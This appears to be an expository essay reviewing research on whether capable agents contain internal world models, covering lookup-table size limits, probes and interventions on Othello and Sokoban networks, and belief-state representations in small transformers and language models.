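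In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth asks for a proof that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world has an internal world model and a search process. Wentworth gives the good regulator theorem "zero credit" towards this, because it shows only that a regulator behaves as if it has a model. Wentworth defines an internal model as a distinct part of the system that takes in observations, answers queries from the search process and is otherwise nearly isolated from the rest of the system.

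A commenter replied with an agent that has no such part. It repeatedly draws some possible models of the world, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly to suit each model in proportion to its score. In the long run, it should reach the same plan as an agent that first forms beliefs and then plans, but it never stores its overall beliefs. It generally needs more computation than that agent, so the commenter suggested trying to prove that the most efficient agents keep modelling and planning separate. Such a proof would have to assume that the agent is efficient as well as successful.

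### When a table is too big

A table has to grow with the number of situations it covers, whereas a program that calculates the answers can stay the same length. Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) uses this to put a lower limit on the size of a table. If a table has M inputs and M outputs, all different, even the most efficient encoding takes at least

2M log₂(2M) bits.

For example, a program of a million bits that answers 32,000 such inputs correctly can't be just a table. If many inputs share the same output, the limit is lower, because the table can use short codes for common outputs.

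This argument needs a limit on the program's size, which the regret theorems don't include. The limit is a weak form of minimality, since the program can be much longer than necessary as long as it is shorter than the table. The argument also needs many tests. In the 20-state environment that Richens and colleagues used, their original proof would need about 100,000 bets. A table of those bets, at one bit each, takes only about 12 kilobytes, so most modern networks would have room for it.

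Even a very large set of tests rules out only a pure lookup table. A program could calculate the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square in a ten-entry table. Harwood counts this as actually computing the function, even though part of the program is a table, because the program has a fixed length and is right for every input. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what mixture of calculation and stored answers it uses.

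### Reading a variable and changing it

Researchers usually look for a model inside a network by using a probe, a small model trained to predict some variable from the network's internal activity. If the probe works on new data, the activity contains information about the variable. But the network may never use that information. For example, it may carry information about an irrelevant colour through all its layers. A complex probe may also do part of the computation itself. It could, for instance, calculate the position in a board game from the activity of a network that had stored only the list of moves.

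To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers change the network's activity so that the probe reads a different value. They then check whether the output changes as it should if the variable had that value. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. The warning applies to anyone who assumes the network will respond this way, but an experiment tests whether it does, and some networks don't.

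### The board in Othello networks

In Othello, two players take turns to place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move from only the list of squares played so far. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

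Harwood's limit also rules out a pure table here. The network has about 25 million 32-bit weights, which hold 800 million bits in total. The 3.8 million test games contain roughly 200 million different move sequences, and a table with one legal reply to each would take about 7 billion bits.

The best probe misread the state of 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% when probing a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then altered one disc at a time in the network's internal board. Checked against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's top predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards are a particularly good test because the network can't have memorised the right moves for them.

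These probes were small neural networks, because linear probes, which only add up weighted activities, had misread at least 20% of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes were right 99.6% of the time when trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. Adding a probe's direction to the activity was enough to change how the network represented a disc, with 0.10 errors per position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models learned the board's layout.

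The networks were trained only to predict the next move, but in random play the legal moves depend entirely on the board and whose turn it is. The networks were also close to optimal. The results therefore support the claim that near-optimal success on varied enough tests requires information about the state, and they also show that the network uses this information. However, as Richens and colleagues point out, a representation of the current state is not yet a model of how actions change it. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, which is closer to such a model.

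### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found evidence that the network follows a game using a collection of rules, whereas people usually update one board after each move. One rule is that if a player has just taken square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

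Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a particular move legal. For 75% of them, the researchers found a single unit in the middle layers that almost perfectly detected either the pattern itself or a small group of patterns allowing the same move. They couldn't rule out that the network also uses one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it uses only a large collection of independent rules.

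Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted short decision trees to the 2,048 units in one layer and got a good fit for 913. They then switched off the units that detected a particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, this nearly eliminated the predicted move in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of those where a different pattern made it legal. This suggests that the units do roughly what the trees describe, but the small effect suggests that other mechanisms contribute. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* adds mild evidence against single units following readable rules, because one proposed set of rules for flipping discs turned out to be wrong.

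The network doesn't always need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Changing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it probably combines the board with simpler clues.

A set of hundreds of local rules has a much longer description than the rules of Othello, so the network seems to contain the right state without being minimal in the sense of having a short description. But a commenter on the 2024 report doubted that a transformer of this size could use a much shorter method, because the finished board for one move exists only in the later layers, too late for the earlier layers to use it in working out the next board. According to the report, the network may also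 be too large for its task, since one of the same size can learn chess, and a smaller network might have to find a more compact method.

### Plans in Sokoban

The Othello networks predicted legal moves but weren't trained to choose good ones. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning and had no component designed to predict what would happen next.

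The design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), where the agent received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.01 points per step. This scoring rewards short solutions, but not accurate predictions. The architecture does help with prediction, because each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times before each move.

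Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers for its square. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start, the routes became more accurate, as expected if the agent was using the time to search.

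For the intervention, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that the probes read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, either by walking it or by pushing a box along it.

| Layer changed | Walks the long way | With random directions | Pushes the box the long way | With random directions |
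|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random directions varied a lot between sets, so the small difference for boxes in the first layer is weaker evidence than the rest. But overall, the agent clearly acts on the plans that the probes read. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses how the weights of a Sokoban network of this kind build such plans.

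Every level is a different puzzle, so the agent faced something like a rich set of tasks, and learning to solve them evidently led it to represent the future. But the probes detect what the agent itself is going to do. Such a plan is closer to Baltieri and colleagues' joint model of agent and environment than to a full model of the environment, which would also cover pushes the agent does not plan to make. Bush and colleagues do show examples in which the agent drops a blocked route and finds another, which suggests that it evaluates alternatives. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

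### Posteriors in small transformers

Wentworth's theorem predicts, more specifically, that an agent's memory should correspond to the posterior. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested a similar idea with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Someone who knows how the machine works but sees only the symbols can calculate the exact posterior over its states.

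They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol. The first machine, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each posterior corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the possible posteriors form a fractal. A linear probe of the network's final layer reproduced the fractal, even for sequences they had not used to fit the probe. When they shuffled the posteriors among the sequences, the pattern collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

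However, the next-symbol probabilities in Mess3 are arranged much like the posteriors, so a network that represented only its next prediction could produce a similar picture. The second machine avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so remembering the first bit doesn't help with prediction until the third.

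This machine has 36 possible posteriors, and the network represented them separately even though many lead to the same next prediction. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the posteriors (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched those between the next predictions (0.31). The researchers could read the posteriors only by combining activity from all the layers, because the final layer no longer represented them separately.

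Although each prediction concerns only the next symbol, training also adjusts the activity at one position to improve predictions at later ones. Later symbols therefore play the same role as the later tasks in Wentworth's setup. A transformer could look back at the original symbols, so the theorem doesn't require it to store the posterior at every step. The experiment supports the claim that networks contain the posterior, but finding it with a probe doesn't show that the activity contains nothing else.

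### Whether the network uses the posterior

Shai and colleagues didn't intervene on the posteriors they found. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) intervened on them in the same Mess3 network. They used two kinds of linear probe, ordinary regression and ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. The table gives the average squared errors. The steering error measures how far the network's output was from the correct prediction for the altered posterior.

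| Probe | Error in reading the posterior | Error in steering the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| With the penalty | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The ordinary probe read the posterior about 40 times more accurately but was about 100 times worse at steering. Emneby and colleagues explain this with a formula for the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction of the activity:

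w = c / (v + λ/n).

Here c is the covariance between the activity in that direction and the variable, v is the variance of the activity, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without the penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe puts most of its weight on the direction in which the activity hardly varies. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

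This is strong evidence that decoding a variable doesn't show which activity the network uses, or whether it uses the variable at all. It is also good evidence that the Mess3 network uses the posterior, because the right intervention changed its predictions almost exactly as the theory requires. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which looks for posteriors in transformers that model interacting agents, also adds an intervention and compares it with unrelated edits.

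The evidence from pre-trained language models is more mixed. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave such models sequences from hidden Markov models and steered their predictions by changing the posterior. In OLMo-2-1B, however, even replacing the whole internal state at the chosen point failed to steer the output, although a probe could read the posterior well. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found readable posteriors for 40 hidden Markov models, but the language models' predictions resembled those of simpler processes with shorter memories. The language models did not make optimal use of information in their activity that would have improved their predictions.

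The training text can also make a posterior easier to read than expected. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. A probe could read the posterior over those states, though it was noisier than an ideal observer's. A control model that had seen all eight states but had not learned how one leads to another scored only about 0.08 lower in R², so most of the probe's success came from recognising the current state rather than from knowledge of how the states change.

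### Two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on games from two versions of Othello without labelling the games by version. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many sequences of moves are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards, so the best prediction depends on the probability of each version.

The networks predicted almost optimally. A probe could read the probability of each version with about 90% accuracy from the fifth of eight layers onwards. Intervening on a small group of components could also steer the choice between versions. Among moves legal in only one version, those legal under the ordinary rules normally received 48% of the probability, and the intervention could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%. The network thus used something close to a posterior over the two sets of rules.

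In another variant, a move removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Games played by these rules very soon include a move illegal in ordinary Othello, so a long sequence legal in both games almost certainly comes from the ordinary one. For such sequences, probes read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy and the variant's board with 67%. The network seems to mostly stop tracking the variant's board once it is almost irrelevant, as a minimal memory would. But steering an early layer towards the variant raised the accuracy for the variant's board to 77%, so the network can still recover part of what it had dropped.
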